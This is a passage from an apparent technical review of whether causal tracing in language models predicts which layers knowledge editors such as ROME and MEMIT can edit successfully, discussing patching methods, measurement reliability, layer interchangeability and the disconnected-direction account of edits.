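Datta and colleagues found that choosing layers by tracing worked better on zsRE than choosing them at random. Their baseline was the average result of three randomly chosen layers. The table shows the overall scores.

| Model | Random layers | Tracing | Gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|
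| GPT-2 XL | 0.635 | 0.694 | 0.711 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.831 | 0.855 | 0.862 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.709 | 0.751 | 0.782 |

The gradient method beat random choice by 8.69 percent on average. Tracing beat it by about 6 percent, roughly 70 percent of the gradient method's improvement, and did no worse than random choice overall in any of the three models. The baseline used only three random layers, though, so a single bad draw near the top of a model would lower it considerably. On paraphrases in Gemma3-12B, tracing scored 70 percent and random choice 77 percent, but tracing made up for this by disturbing unrelated answers less.

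Despite their own result, Hase and colleagues agree that tracing has helped editors by showing the importance of early-to-middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject's name, which is also where ROME works best on average. The token position may be more valuable to know than the layer. A ten-token prompt has ten possible positions at each layer, so knowing the position in advance cuts the search to about a tenth. Hase and colleagues add that the evidence for the position also comes from averages, and that a regression on individual facts would be stronger evidence. An editor should still test the position on a new architecture, since tracing pointed to the first subject token in one small masked diffusion model, but the model was easier to edit at the last.

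Tracing was less decisive about which component to edit. Meng and colleagues needed editing experiments to show that MLP weights were a better choice than attention weights.

Knowing roughly which layers to edit can also be enough to improve on a poor default. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, choosing layers by tracing scored 4.1 points higher than editing the last three layers. The test used questions about the edited image whose answers should change along with the edited fact. Letting a separate module choose layers for each input added only 1.2 points more.

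That module reads the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt, just before and just after each MLP layer. It converts both states into probabilities using the matrix that normally produces the model's output, and then scores the layer by how much it raises the log-probability of the new answer y:

$$c_\ell = \log P_{after}^{(\ell)}(y) - \log P_{before}^{(\ell)}(y)$$

The editor changes the layers with the highest scores. The score is based on the new answer, so it identifies layers that already push the model toward that answer but does not show where the model stores the old one. Scoring takes less computation than tracing, but the module still relies on earlier tracing of multimodal models to limit its choice to the upper half of the model.

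The comparison has no error bars, and the ranking depends on which score is used. On unrelated questions about the same image, whose answers should not change, the traced layers did worst, scoring 17.4 percent, against 19.8 for the last three layers and 19.7 for the module. It is also unclear which model produced the numbers. The caption names Gemma3, but every figure for the last three layers matches one the paper reports elsewhere for a different model, InternVL3.5.

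### How editors choose layers now

Many editors still choose layers by tracing. *Moir*, a typical example from 2026, studies how to stop edits from damaging a model's mathematical and coding abilities, and treats layer choice only as a setup step. It used average traces to choose layers 9 to 14 in OLMo-2, 3 to 8 in Llama-3.1 and 12 to 17 in Qwen3, all instruction-tuned models.

The averages behind these choices are based on only 41 to 62 of the 100 prompts per model, which makes them less reliable. *Moir* uses a prompt only if noise lowers the probability of the right answer by more than one percentage point. Further training can also move the peak of the trace. In Qwen3-8B, the peak was at layer 8 in the base model and at layer 14 after instruction tuning, and the two sets of six layers, 6 to 11 and 12 to 17, do not overlap. *Moir* traced both versions separately, but someone who reused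 the base model's layers for the tuned model would have edited a different part of the network.

Some researchers combine tracing with direct tests, as Friedman and Song did for Gemma-2-2B. They list as a limitation of their work that tracing is unreliable for finding the best layer. Others sweep the layers directly, as Yoon and colleagues did for Llama 3 in 2024 and Park and Jo did for masked diffusion models in 2026.

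A third group edits layers at fixed positions. In the multimodal paper's main experiments, the editor MEND changed the last three layers of all three models, despite their different architectures. This approach requires no setup, but it was the worst of the three options for questions that depend on the edited fact.

### What a practitioner should do, and what it costs

Anyone using a common model and a ROME-style editor should start with the published default layer and check it on a sample of their own facts. For GPT-2 XL, the default is hard to improve on. For another model, or a version with further training, a small sweep across layers is the safest way to find a good one.

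For GPT-J, an eight-layer sweep takes less time than tracing the same facts, and it measures the result the editor wants. The running times Hase and colleagues report work out to about 5.5 seconds per edit and 66 seconds per trace, so tracing one fact takes as long as about twelve edits.

At that speed, testing 100 facts at eight evenly spaced layers of GPT-J would take about an hour and a quarter. Testing six more layers around the best one would add 55 minutes, and comparing the two best layers on 300 new facts would add another 55, for a total of about three hours. The comparison needs new facts because the top score in a sweep is partly due to chance, so it will be slightly too high on the original sample.

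The sample should resemble the facts to be edited, especially in the length of the answers. It should include paraphrases, neighboring subjects, and some descriptions of the subject to detect essence drift. Different layers score best on different tests, so the practitioner has to decide beforehand how much damage is acceptable. One workable rule is to drop any layer that fails too often on the original prompt, then choose among the rest by the scores that matter most for the application. With 100 facts and a success rate near 90 percent, the standard error is about 3 points, so differences of a point or two between layers are not worth pursuing.

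Testing layers takes longer with larger models and slower editors. At the 8.7 seconds per fact that Park and Jo report for LLaDA, testing 100 facts in each of its 29 four-layer windows would take about seven hours. In such cases, the gradient method is useful for shortlisting layers, which the practitioner can then test with real edits. Tracing is harder to justify for multimodal models, because long image inputs make every run slow. The multimodal paper's timing table gives 392 seconds to trace one input in a 2.7-billion-parameter model, and its text gives 571 seconds. Even at the lower figure, tracing 100 inputs would take almost eleven hours, while the module that scores layers from a single run takes less than five milliseconds per input.

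## Could the tracing measurement be at fault?

Tracing might fail to predict edit success because it is a poor measure of where a model stores a fact. Each fact could have a definite location, and edits could work best there, but the traces would be too inaccurate to show it. The case for this explanation is fairly strong, because a fact's trace depends on how the experimenter hides the subject, how many layers they restore at once and how they word the prompt. The first two choices can't change where the model stores the fact, and the third shouldn't.

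### Noise and swapped subjects

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching, a family of tests that copy internal states from one run of a model into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two ways of hiding the subject. The first, used in the original tracing experiments, adds random noise. The second swaps in a similar subject, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower, so that the model still receives an ordinary prompt. They built 145 pairs of factual prompts and restored MLP outputs at the last subject token in GPT-2 XL, five layers at a time.

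The effects peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak hardly stood out with swapped subjects. Across several window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swaps.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occurred in training, and they tested this in GPT-2 small. Their prompts resembled "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end in "Mary". Certain attention heads (units within an attention layer) copy the right name into the answer. On clean prompts, these heads put 58 percent of their attention on Mary. When the names were swapped, the heads behaved normally, with the two roles exchanged. When noise was added instead, they put 26 percent of their attention on one name and 21 percent on the other. Restoring an earlier group of heads to their clean state brought back the model's full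 preference for "Mary" in the swapped prompts, but only about half of it in the noised ones.

So noise can do damage that restoring the right component doesn't repair. If the same happens with facts, a small tracing effect could mean that the noise broke something later in the model, even though the restored layers carry the fact.

How recovery is scored also matters. Hase and colleagues use the probability of the right answer. Zhang and Nanda also tried the logit difference, which is the gap between the model's raw scores for the right answer and for the swapped subject's answer. With noise, the total effect at the last subject token was 1.74 times the total at the subject's middle tokens when they used probability, but 0.77 times when they used the logit difference. Hase and colleagues' main regressions take each layer's largest effect across all tokens, so changing the score could change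 which token that effect comes from.

Noise doesn't always produce sharper peaks than swaps do. In GPT-J, swapping the numbers in addition and subtraction problems gave peaks up to four times as sharp as noise did. Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps wherever a suitable replacement exists, but they don't claim that the noise results are illusory.

Other evidence suggests that the early site is real. Meng and colleagues report that their traces are robust to different noise settings, and the Mamba study found an early site at the last subject token using swapped subjects. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) replaced the noise with a fixed value, chosen to minimize incidental damage to the model, and located factual recall more precisely than noise did. This suggests that noise blurs the location of facts more than it creates a false one. But these results are averages over many facts.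 If noise distorts each fact's trace differently, the distortions could largely cancel in an average and still make a fact-level comparison unreliable.

### How the window moves the peak

Tracing effects grow as the experimenter restores more layers together, which skews the results near both ends of the model, where fewer layers fit in the window. Hase and colleagues use GPT-J, which has 28 layers, as an example. With a window of ten, the effect plotted at layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10, while the effect plotted at layer 1 comes from restoring only layers 1 to 5, because there are no layers below it. If the lowest layers carry a fact, its tracing effect will therefore tend to peak at layer 5. At the top of the model, the shorter window likewise favors layer 24 over layer 28.

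Shrinking the window moved clumps of facts from layer 5 toward layer 1 and from layer 24 toward layer 28, although neither the facts nor the model had changed. The paper's default window of five layers has a milder version of this problem, because it restores only three layers for an effect plotted at layer 1, four at layer 2, and all five from layer 3 upward.

Clipping can mislead anyone who compares layers or looks for the peak of a single trace. It affects the comparison across facts much less, because at any given layer the test restores the same set of layers for every fact.

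Restoring a window of layers together also measures something different from the layers' individual contributions. Zhang and Nanda restored single MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, added up the effects of neighboring layers and compared the sum with the effect of restoring those layers together. The peak joint effect was 1.40 times the peak sum for a window of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. For example, if restoring each of five layers alone raised the right answer's probability by 2 percentage points, the sum would be 10 points, but at a ratio of 1.75, restoring them together would raise it by 17.5 points.

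They offer two possible reasons for the excess. Restoring several layers together may stop corrupted information from passing through the window, or the layers may together perform a step that none can do alone. In either case, the effect comes from the layers as a group. ROME changes only one layer, and restoring single layers in GPT-2 XL produced a fairly weak peak, at layer 15. This could explain a mismatch for ROME. It is less convincing for MEMIT and five-layer fine-tuning, which changed the same five layers that the test restored and showed the same lack of a relationship.

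### How the wording moves the peak

The Eiffel Tower and Space Needle traces by Benz and colleagues show how far the peak can move when the wording changes. The table lists the prompts for these few examples, including a third one for the Space Needle.

| Prompt | Traced layer |
|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |
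| The Space Needle is located in downtown | 18 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | 14 |
| In the downtown district you will spot the iconic Space Needle of | 14 |

Benz and colleagues say the variation needs a proper study. They also note that the results tended to fall in a similar region of the model. All six peaks lie between layers 12 and 20 of 48, but the exact layer varies.

The Space Needle prompts show one way that wording can interfere. In the two prompts that end in "downtown", "Seattle" was among the model's ten most likely next tokens by layer 2 or 3. Benz and colleagues think the model was matching "Seattle" to the word "downtown", because "Seattle" no longer appeared that early when they moved "downtown" away from the end. So part of the answer can come from words that have no noise added to them.

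When the curve is nearly flat, a slight change can also shift its peak by several layers. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, found that many factual traces don't show the standard pattern of an early MLP site and a late attention site. The regressions are less vulnerable to shifts in the peak because they use the curve's height at a given layer, not the peak's position.

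The shifts may be real rather than measurement error. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) took 1,000 prompts for the same grammatical task, written in different templates, and found a circuit in GPT-2 small for each prompt. A circuit is a small set of connections inside a model that produces a particular behavior. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within a group but hardly at all between groups. The researchers conclude that the model really uses different circuits for different templates.

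If facts behave the same way, all three Eiffel Tower traces could be correct, each for its own wording. Averaging them would not help locate the fact, because it would have no single location. This would not explain the weak correlations with the rewrite score, since Hase and colleagues traced and edited each fact with the same prompt. But it could help explain why tracing predicts the paraphrase score so poorly, because that score depends on wordings they did not trace.

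### How unreliability weakens a correlation

The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variation that reflects real differences, here between facts, with the rest being random error. One can estimate it by measuring each fact twice under equivalent conditions and correlating the two sets of results. Random error weakens any correlation with another variable, by an amount that depends on the reliability of both:

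$$r_{observed} = r_{true}\,\sqrt{R_{trace}\,R_{edit}}$$

Here R is the reliability of the tracing effect or of the edit score. The formula assumes that the errors in the two measurements are unrelated to each other and to the true values.

Suppose that the true correlation between location and edit success is 0.5, that tracing has a reliability of 0.4, and that the edit score has a reliability of 0.9. These numbers are invented. The observed correlation would be

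$$0.5 \times \sqrt{0.4 \times 0.9} = 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.30$$

Poor reliability could cut the share of variation that tracing explains from 25 percent to 9 percent, making a useful measure look nearly useless.

But random error can only move a correlation toward zero, not change its sign, because the square root is never negative. Correcting the −0.13 observed at layer 6 of GPT-J with the invented reliabilities above would give −0.13 / 0.6, or about −0.22, which is even further from what the storage hypothesis predicts.

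At most other layers the correlation was close to zero, and measurement error could be hiding a real correlation there. With 652 facts, the 95 percent confidence interval around an observed correlation of zero reaches up to about 0.08. For each size of true correlation, the table shows the highest reliability tracing could have and still produce an observed correlation of 0.08 or less.

| True correlation | Edit score reliability of 0.9 | Edit score reliability of 0.3 |
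|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 9% |
| 0.3 | 8% | 24% |
| 0.2 | 18% | 53% |

The last column allows for the possibility that rewrite scores, most of which sit just below their ceiling, contain little real variation between facts.

No published study seems to have measured the reliability of causal tracing for single facts. The nearest evidence is in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025), which calculated the exact causal effect of each connection in GPT-2 small, one input at a time, on simple language tasks. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across inputs was often close to half its average. Much of this variation may reflect real differences between the inputs, so it doesn't measure reliability. A fact-level comparison needs real differences of this kind between facts.

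Méloux and colleagues also point out that the effect is an exact quantity once the input and the corruption are fixed. Tracing a fact twice with identical noise would give identical results, so any unreliability must come from choices that could have been different, such as the strength of the noise. When they varied that strength, the set of connections that appeared important changed. They did not test factual recall, so the size of the problem for causal tracing remains unknown.

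The Fact Forcing results give a rough lower limit on tracing's reliability. In that task, the correlation between tracing effects and the success of five-layer fine-tuning was about 0.3. According to the formula, an observed correlation can't exceed the square root of tracing's reliability, so the reliability should be at least 0.3², or 9 percent. It is probably well above this, since 9 percent would require a perfect underlying relationship and perfectly measured edits. However, both scores in Fact Forcing depend on the right answer's probability under noise, which could inflate the correlation.

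If 9 percent is the minimum, the table nearly rules out a true correlation of 0.5. A correlation of 0.3 is possible only if the edit scores are also unreliable. At many layers, noisy traces could obscure a correlation of 0.2, but that would explain only 4 percent of the variation in edit success, even with perfect measurements of both tracing effects and edit success.

### The same result with other measures

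If an arbitrary choice in the tracing test were hiding a strong relationship, changing that choice should reveal it. Hase and colleagues tried three such changes to the test on GPT-J.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* widened the tracing window from five layers to ten, to match the original work, and repeated the regressions for all the editing tasks and editors. The R² values were nearly identical. The paper then used only the effect at the last subject token, where ROME makes its change, instead of the largest effect across tokens, and found no positive correlation with the rewrite score at any layer.

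The third change replaced tracing with representation zeroing. The experimenter runs the model on the ordinary prompt and sets the outputs of five neighboring MLP layers to zero at the subject's tokens. The localization effect is the share of the answer's original probability that is lost, so a fall from 0.40 to 0.10 gives an effect of 0.75. Zeroing measures how much the answer depends on those layers, whereas tracing measures how far they can restore the answer after noise has removed it. The correlations were again near zero across layers, both for the rewrite score and for the average of the rewrite, paraphrase and neighborhood scores.

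Zeroing is the most informative of these checks because it uses no random noise, so the result can't be explained by an unlucky draw or a badly chosen noise level. Other methods also tend to identify the same general area as tracing, as gradient attribution and MLP knockout did in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*.

The checks don't address the concerns about abnormal states or joint effects, because zeros are as abnormal for the model as noise and the zeroing used a window of five layers. No one seems to have published the fact-level regression with swapped subjects, with single-layer effects or with traces averaged over several wordings. Zhang and Nanda's prompt pairs would be enough for a first attempt with swapped subjects. Using each pair in both directions would give 290 traces, usually enough to detect a correlation of 0.2.

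### How much measurement error could explain

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes random error from a mismatch between what a method measures and what researchers use it to claim. Tracing could be repeatable and still measure something other than storage, such as how well a layer's output survives the damage that noise does elsewhere. The reliability formula does not account for this mismatch, and averaging more traces would not remove it. Swapping in a different subject instead of adding noise might remove it.

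ROME's rewrite scores would be hard to predict even from a perfect measure of location, because ROME changes nearly every answer at nearly every layer.

Random error may be hiding a weak relationship between tracing and the paraphrase score, so better traces could make more difference there. But removing that error would also make the somewhat negative relationship between tracing and the average of ROME's three edit scores more negative. Measurement error probably explains part of why the fact-level correlations are weak, but it does not explain why edits succeed at layers far from a fact's trace.

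## Why can an edit succeed at a layer that tracing does not point to?

Researchers use causal tracing and knowledge editing to answer different questions. In tracing, they look for the internal vectors that carry a fact while the model answers a prompt, without changing the weights. In editing, they look for a change to the weights that would make the model answer differently.

Suppose the MLP outputs of layers 8 to 12 together add 4 points to a model's raw score for "Spain", and no other layer favors one country over another. Adding noise to the subject removes those 4 points, and restoring layers 8 to 12 brings them back, so the trace peaks there. Then suppose an edit makes layer 20 add 9 points to the score for "Sweden" whenever the prompt is about this university. "Sweden" now beats "Spain" by 5 points. The edit works at layer 20 even though layers 8 to 12 did supply the old answer, as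 the trace showed.

Hase and colleagues draw the same distinction in their discussion. They still think tracing gives information about where MLP representations contain a fact, but they treat the best place to intervene as a separate question. This distinction shows that the best layer to edit can differ from the one tracing identifies, but it doesn't explain why edits work at so many layers.

### Overriding what other layers add

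Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override the information that other layers add to the residual stream. They summarize the idea as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

The way ROME works makes this plausible. ROME uses gradient descent through the whole model to find a new value strong enough to outweigh the layers that still favor the old answer. It then writes that value with a rank-one formula, which uses the old matrix only to calculate how far the old output is from the new value. The formula doesn't require the layer to have stored this fact, or any fact, because it would produce a matrix that maps the subject's key to the new value even if the old matrix were all zeros.

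An edit can override a fact in two ways, depending on whether the edited layer comes after or before the traced layers. If a fact traces to layers 1 to 3 of GPT-J and ROME edits layer 6, the edit adds the new value to a residual stream that already contains the old information, so the new value has to outweigh it. If the fact traces to layers 16 to 20, the edit changes the subject's vector before it reaches those layers, which may then stop adding the old answer or even start adding the new one.

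Under the proposal, edits should work at any layer from which the new value can still reach the answer, whether or not the layer has a large tracing effect. Dream fits this prediction. It is the diffusion model in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* that could be edited successfully well beyond the layers that tracing identified.

The override explanation also predicts that the old information should survive somewhere in the model. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, found that placing certain text before the question can make edited Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models return to their original answers, and that attention in later layers helps restore those answers. This fits the override explanation, but the added text always mentioned or described the old answer, so some of the reversals may come from copying the prompt rather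 than from a stored fact that survived the edit.

### Can one layer stand in for another?

Hase and colleagues raise an objection to their own proposal. Earlier research found that rearranging a transformer's layers greatly damages its performance. If later layers depend on receiving the right information from earlier ones, the layer where a new fact enters the residual stream should matter.

Later experiments suggest that the middle layers tolerate changes better than this. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that deleting any single layer except the first barely worsened a model's predictions. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark deleted single layers and swapped adjacent ones in four GPT-2 models, including GPT-2 XL, and four Pythia models. Without retraining, the altered models kept 72 to 95 percent of their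 original accuracy at predicting the next token. But changing the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two in the Pythia models. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, which Lad and colleagues take as evidence that some operations can happen in either order.

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, likewise found that the middle layers are surprisingly uniform and differ from the lowest and last layers. On some kinds of problems, models still worked when layers were skipped, reordered, or run in parallel.

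This tolerance has limits. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) found a sharp boundary at layer 6 of Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model. Accuracy collapsed when a skipped or repeated block of layers crossed that boundary. But repeating layers 18 to 22 slightly improved accuracy on a set of exam questions, and skipping layers above 25 made little difference.

How interchangeable the layers look also depends on the test. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, distinguishes between replacing one layer with a copy of another and exchanging the positions of two layers. An exchange is milder because both layers still run. Garcia measured the change in the model's output probabilities with the KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes, and treated values below 0.10 as small. In GPT-2 Medium, replacement stayed below 0.10 for 98 of the 276 pairs of layers. The most similar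 pairs were nearly all among layers 4 to 8 of 24, counting from zero, and no other layer could replace the first.

In Qwen3-8B, however, the average for adjacent layers was 1.13, more than ten times the threshold. Three adjacent pairs gave no finite value in one direction, and two of those pairs included layer 6, where *Programs-of-Layers* found its boundary. So the claim that one layer can substitute for another holds fairly well for the middle of GPT-2 Medium but poorly for Qwen3-8B.

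All these experiments disrupt the model more than an edit does. Moving a layer disturbs everything it does, for every token. A ROME edit leaves nearly all of the layer's work in place and adds one new output for one subject, which gradient descent optimizes to suit the layers above. Two layers could therefore both be easy to edit even if neither could replace the other.

Removing or moving the first layer harms models more than removing or moving any other, yet ROME's average rewrite score at layer 1 of GPT-J was above 96 percent. The swapping studies didn't include GPT-J, but the first layer was critical in every model family that Lad and colleagues tested this way. If the same is true of GPT-J, layers don't have to be interchangeable for an override to work, and the objection is much weaker.

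The swapping results are still relevant to how an override might work. If the middle layers read and write information in a common format, a vector that means "Sweden" at layer 9 should mean roughly the same at layer 13. Researchers could test this by computing ROME's new value at one layer and writing it at another without repeating the search. Success would show that the layers share a format for facts, though the override proposal doesn't depend on this, because ROME normally computes a separate value for each layer. In Qwen3-8B, the transfer would probably fail across layer 6. Experiments on ordinary text can't settle the question, and Lad and colleagues caution that factual recall may follow a more individual path through the layers than their averages suggest.

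### Facts with concentrated traces

A simpler explanation than overriding is that edits work at nearly every layer because nearly every layer stores part of each fact. The regression on the 74 facts with concentrated traces tested this. If edits had failed at layers that don't store these facts, the tracing effect should have explained a noticeable share of the variation in edit scores, but it added only 0.002 to the R² for ROME.

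The selection rule weakens this test. It accepted a fact only if at most three layers besides the peak reached half of the peak effect, but Hase and colleagues restored five layers at a time. If a single middle layer carried a fact, all five windows containing that layer would show the full effect. That would be four layers besides the peak, so the rule would exclude the fact even though it is precisely localized. A fact carried by a single layer would pass only if that layer were one of the two lowest or two highest, because fewer windows cover those layers.

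The facts from the middle of the model that passed the selection are more localized than most, but they must still depend on several neighboring layers together, because moving the window by a layer or two loses more than half of the effect. Repeating the selection with single-layer restorations would give a cleaner sample, if the effects are large enough to measure. For now, the 74 facts are evidence against the idea that edits work throughout the model only because facts are stored throughout it, though near-perfect rewrite scores would partly hide any link between where a fact is stored and where an edit works.

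### Disconnected and dormant directions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain in more detail how editing an MLP layer could change a fact that the layer doesn't store. They developed this explanation while studying subspace patching, a different technique that copies part of a model's internal state from one prompt to another.

Ordinary patching overwrites all the activations of a component. Subspace patching changes them along a single direction v, a vector of length 1, and leaves everything else as it was. If h is the list of activations inside the MLP layer on the prompt to be changed, and h′ is the list on the source prompt, the patched activations are

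$$h_{patched} = h + (v\cdot h' - v\cdot h)\,v$$

The product v · h measures how far the activations extend along v. The patch replaces the first prompt's value of v · h with the source prompt's value.

Many directions in these activations have no effect on the layer's output. In GPT-2 small, the layer's output matrix turns 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions can't affect the output. Makelov and colleagues call such directions causally disconnected. Activations along a disconnected direction can still differ between prompts, for instance between one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum, but the matrix discards the difference.

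Moving the activations along a dormant direction would change the model's answer. But their value along that direction is nearly the same on both prompts, so in normal use it contributes almost nothing to the difference between the model's answers.

Patching along either direction alone does nothing. With the disconnected direction, the matrix throws the change away. With the dormant one, the two prompts have the same value, so there is no change to copy. But patching along the sum of the two can change the answer. Let d be the disconnected direction and m the dormant one, both of length 1 and at right angles. With v = (d + m)/√2, the layer's output changes by

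$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(d\cdot h' - d\cdot h)\,W_{out}\,m$$

The patch measures how the prompts differ along the disconnected direction and uses that difference to shift the activation along the dormant direction, which can change the answer. As a result, a difference that the layer normally discards now affects an output that was constant across the prompts.

### A network with three hidden units

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number x, computes three hidden values, and combines them into an output y:

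$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x$$

The network copies its input, x, to its output through the third unit. The first unit also contains x, but its output weight is zero, so it is disconnected. The second unit is dormant, meaning it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed.

Take x = 3 as the input to be changed and x′ = 5 as the source. The hidden states are (3, 0, 3) and (5, 0, 5), and the patch direction is (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The measurements along this direction are 3/√2 and 5/√2, which differ by √2. Adding √2 times the direction gives

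$$h_{patched} = (3,0,3) + (1,1,0) = (4,1,3)$$

and the output is 0 · 4 + 2 · 1 + 1 · 3 = 5. The network now behaves as if its input had been 5, yet the third unit, the only one that normally carries the input to the output, still holds 3. The second unit supplies the missing 2.

A change to the weights can do the same. Raising the first unit's output weight from 0 to 2/3 gives an output of 2 + 0 + 3 = 5 for x = 3, without changing the third unit's weight. It also changes the output for other inputs, because a network this small can't change its output for one input alone. In the original network, the first unit's value never reached the output, so the edit's success does not show that this unit carried the signal.

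### Why an MLP layer in between offers a route

One component can write information to the residual stream that another reads many layers later. Makelov and colleagues argue that almost any MLP layer between them will still contain the two directions needed for a patch there to work.

The direction that can move the answer exists because the output matrix has more inputs than outputs and can produce any output vector. Some combination of the layer's activations will therefore produce whatever vector the later component reads. The direction that distinguishes the prompts exists because the layer's input is the residual stream. Information in the stream that distinguishes the prompts will also affect the layer's activations, including the part that the output matrix discards. The nonlinear step between the two matrices could scramble this distinction, but measurements in GPT-2 small showed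 that the distinction mostly survives in every layer except the first.

Makelov and colleagues tested the account on the task of choosing between two names, as in the sentence where John gives Mary a book. Other researchers had found that the layer 8 MLP in GPT-2 small contributes little to this task. Patching all of its activations moved the model's preference 8 percent the wrong way. Yet patching a single direction, found by gradient descent, removed 46.7 percent of the preference for the right name. Patching the same direction without its disconnected part removed only 13.5 percent. Makelov and colleagues could also find an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, which can't contain anything the model learned.

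They obtained a similar result for facts in GPT-2 XL, using 40 pairs of facts from CounterFact. For each pair, they looked for a direction that would transfer one subject's answer to the other, for example making the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by patching from a prompt about the Colosseum. Patching along these directions often changed the answer. The answer rarely changed when they left out the disconnected part of the direction or patched all of the layer's activations.

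This would explain how a layer can have almost no tracing effect and still be easy to edit. Tracing restores the output that the layer produced in the clean run. Disconnected directions don't affect that output, and dormant ones are nearly the same with or without the right subject, so restoring the output brings back very little of the answer. But an edit can make the layer produce outputs it has never produced before.

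### How closely ROME resembles such a patch

ROME changes weights rather than activations, so Makelov and colleagues had to show that the two kinds of change are comparable. A ROME edit adds a matrix abᵀ to the layer's output matrix W. For activations x, this changes the layer's output by (b · x)a. The vector b determines how strongly the edit responds to a given subject, and a is the change in output that produces the new answer.

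They compared this with an intervention that removes the part of the activations lying along some vector v:

$$x_{new} = x - (v\cdot x)\,v$$

This is a variation on subspace patching. The vector can have any length, because patches along a vector of length 1 were too weak to match ROME, and the intervention doesn't need a source prompt. It changes the layer's output by −(v · x)Wv. To imitate ROME, Wv must point in the same direction as a, and v must respond to subjects in the way that b does, but with the opposite sign. The solution has the form

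$$v = \alpha W^{+}a + u, \qquad Wu = 0$$

Here W⁺a is the smallest set of activations that makes the layer output a, and α is a positive number that sets its scale. The vector u is disconnected, meaning it has no effect on the output, so one can choose it freely to make v respond to the right subject. As before, W⁺a can change the answer, and u can be used to distinguish subjects.

Across layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL's 48, the imitation achieved rewrite scores similar to those of the real ROME edits, responded to nearly the same direction, and changed the layer's output by a similar total amount. When Makelov and colleagues removed u, every rewrite score fell below 0.001.

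Removing u doesn't change Wv, so the intervention could still push toward the new answer, but it lost its response to the subject. This suggests that in these layers, a ROME edit detects the Eiffel Tower almost entirely through information that the original output matrix discarded.

In this experiment, Makelov and colleagues measured only rewriting and the total disturbance to the layer's output. They did not test paraphrases, neighboring subjects or the consequences of the new fact, and they say that a fuller check should include related facts that ought to change. ROME's default layer for GPT-2 XL lies just below the range where the imitation works well, so the account applies better to ROME's success at later layers than to its success at the default layer. Makelov and colleagues also didn't trace the 40 pairs of facts, so we don't know whether the imitation works better where tracing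 effects are small, as the account suggests it should.

### Is the effect an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call this kind of patch an interpretability illusion because it seems to reveal a feature that the layer doesn't use. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject that description. Several of them had developed the gradient-based method that Makelov and colleagues used to find directions.

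Their main argument is that the test of removing the disconnected part would reject a unit that Makelov and colleagues present as genuine. This is the third unit of the small network, which carries the signal. Its direction is (0, 0, 1), which splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). With x = 3 and x′ = 5, patching along the third unit gives 5, but patching along the remainder gives only 3.4, so the unit would fail the test.

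This result depends on leaving the remainder at its short length. Makelov and colleagues describe patching along the subspace that the remainder spans, which means scaling it to length 1 first. The output is then 5, and the third unit passes. According to a footnote in the reply, scaling would make the problem worse, but in this calculation it does the opposite. Scaling still doesn't fix the test, because the misleading direction from the earlier example then gives 5 too. A network with one output has only one connected direction, so every remainder points the same way, and the example is too small to show whether the test can separate genuine directions from misleading ones.

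The argument matters more for the ROME experiment, where Makelov and colleagues did not scale the remainder. The result of 3.4 shows that a direction the network uses can lose most of its effect in this version of the test. The rewrite scores below 0.001 are good evidence that the imitation relies on disconnected directions, but they don't prove by themselves that the edited layers had no part in storing the facts.

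Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. In the name task, the direction that removed 46.7 percent of the model's preference changed its choice in only 4.2 percent of cases. For example, if the probability of the right name fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, the model would lose about half of its preference but still give the same answer. They object that each direction in the factual experiments was fitted to a single pair of facts and never tested on others. They argue it is unsurprising that gradient descent can find some direction that returns a particular answer.

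This is a fair criticism of using the directions to explain how the model recalls facts. It doesn't undermine the account of editing, because ROME also fits its new value to one fact at a time. If an optimizer can easily produce one chosen answer from many different layers, that supports the override proposal.

The two groups largely agree on the central point. Wu and colleagues accept that MLP layers between communicating components will commonly allow such patches, and they call this "a simple fact about the geometry of representations". An edit can use that geometry whatever it is called. The main text of their reply doesn't discuss the comparison with ROME, so it neither supports nor challenges that part of Makelov and colleagues' explanation.

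### An edited birthplace that surfaces early

If an edit overrides a fact instead of rewriting the stored copy, the new answer may take a different path through the model. Benz and colleagues looked for signs of this in GPT-2 XL, using their edit that changes Elon Musk's birthplace from South Africa to Germany. They took the residual stream at each layer and applied the matrix that normally produces the model's output, which shows the token the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

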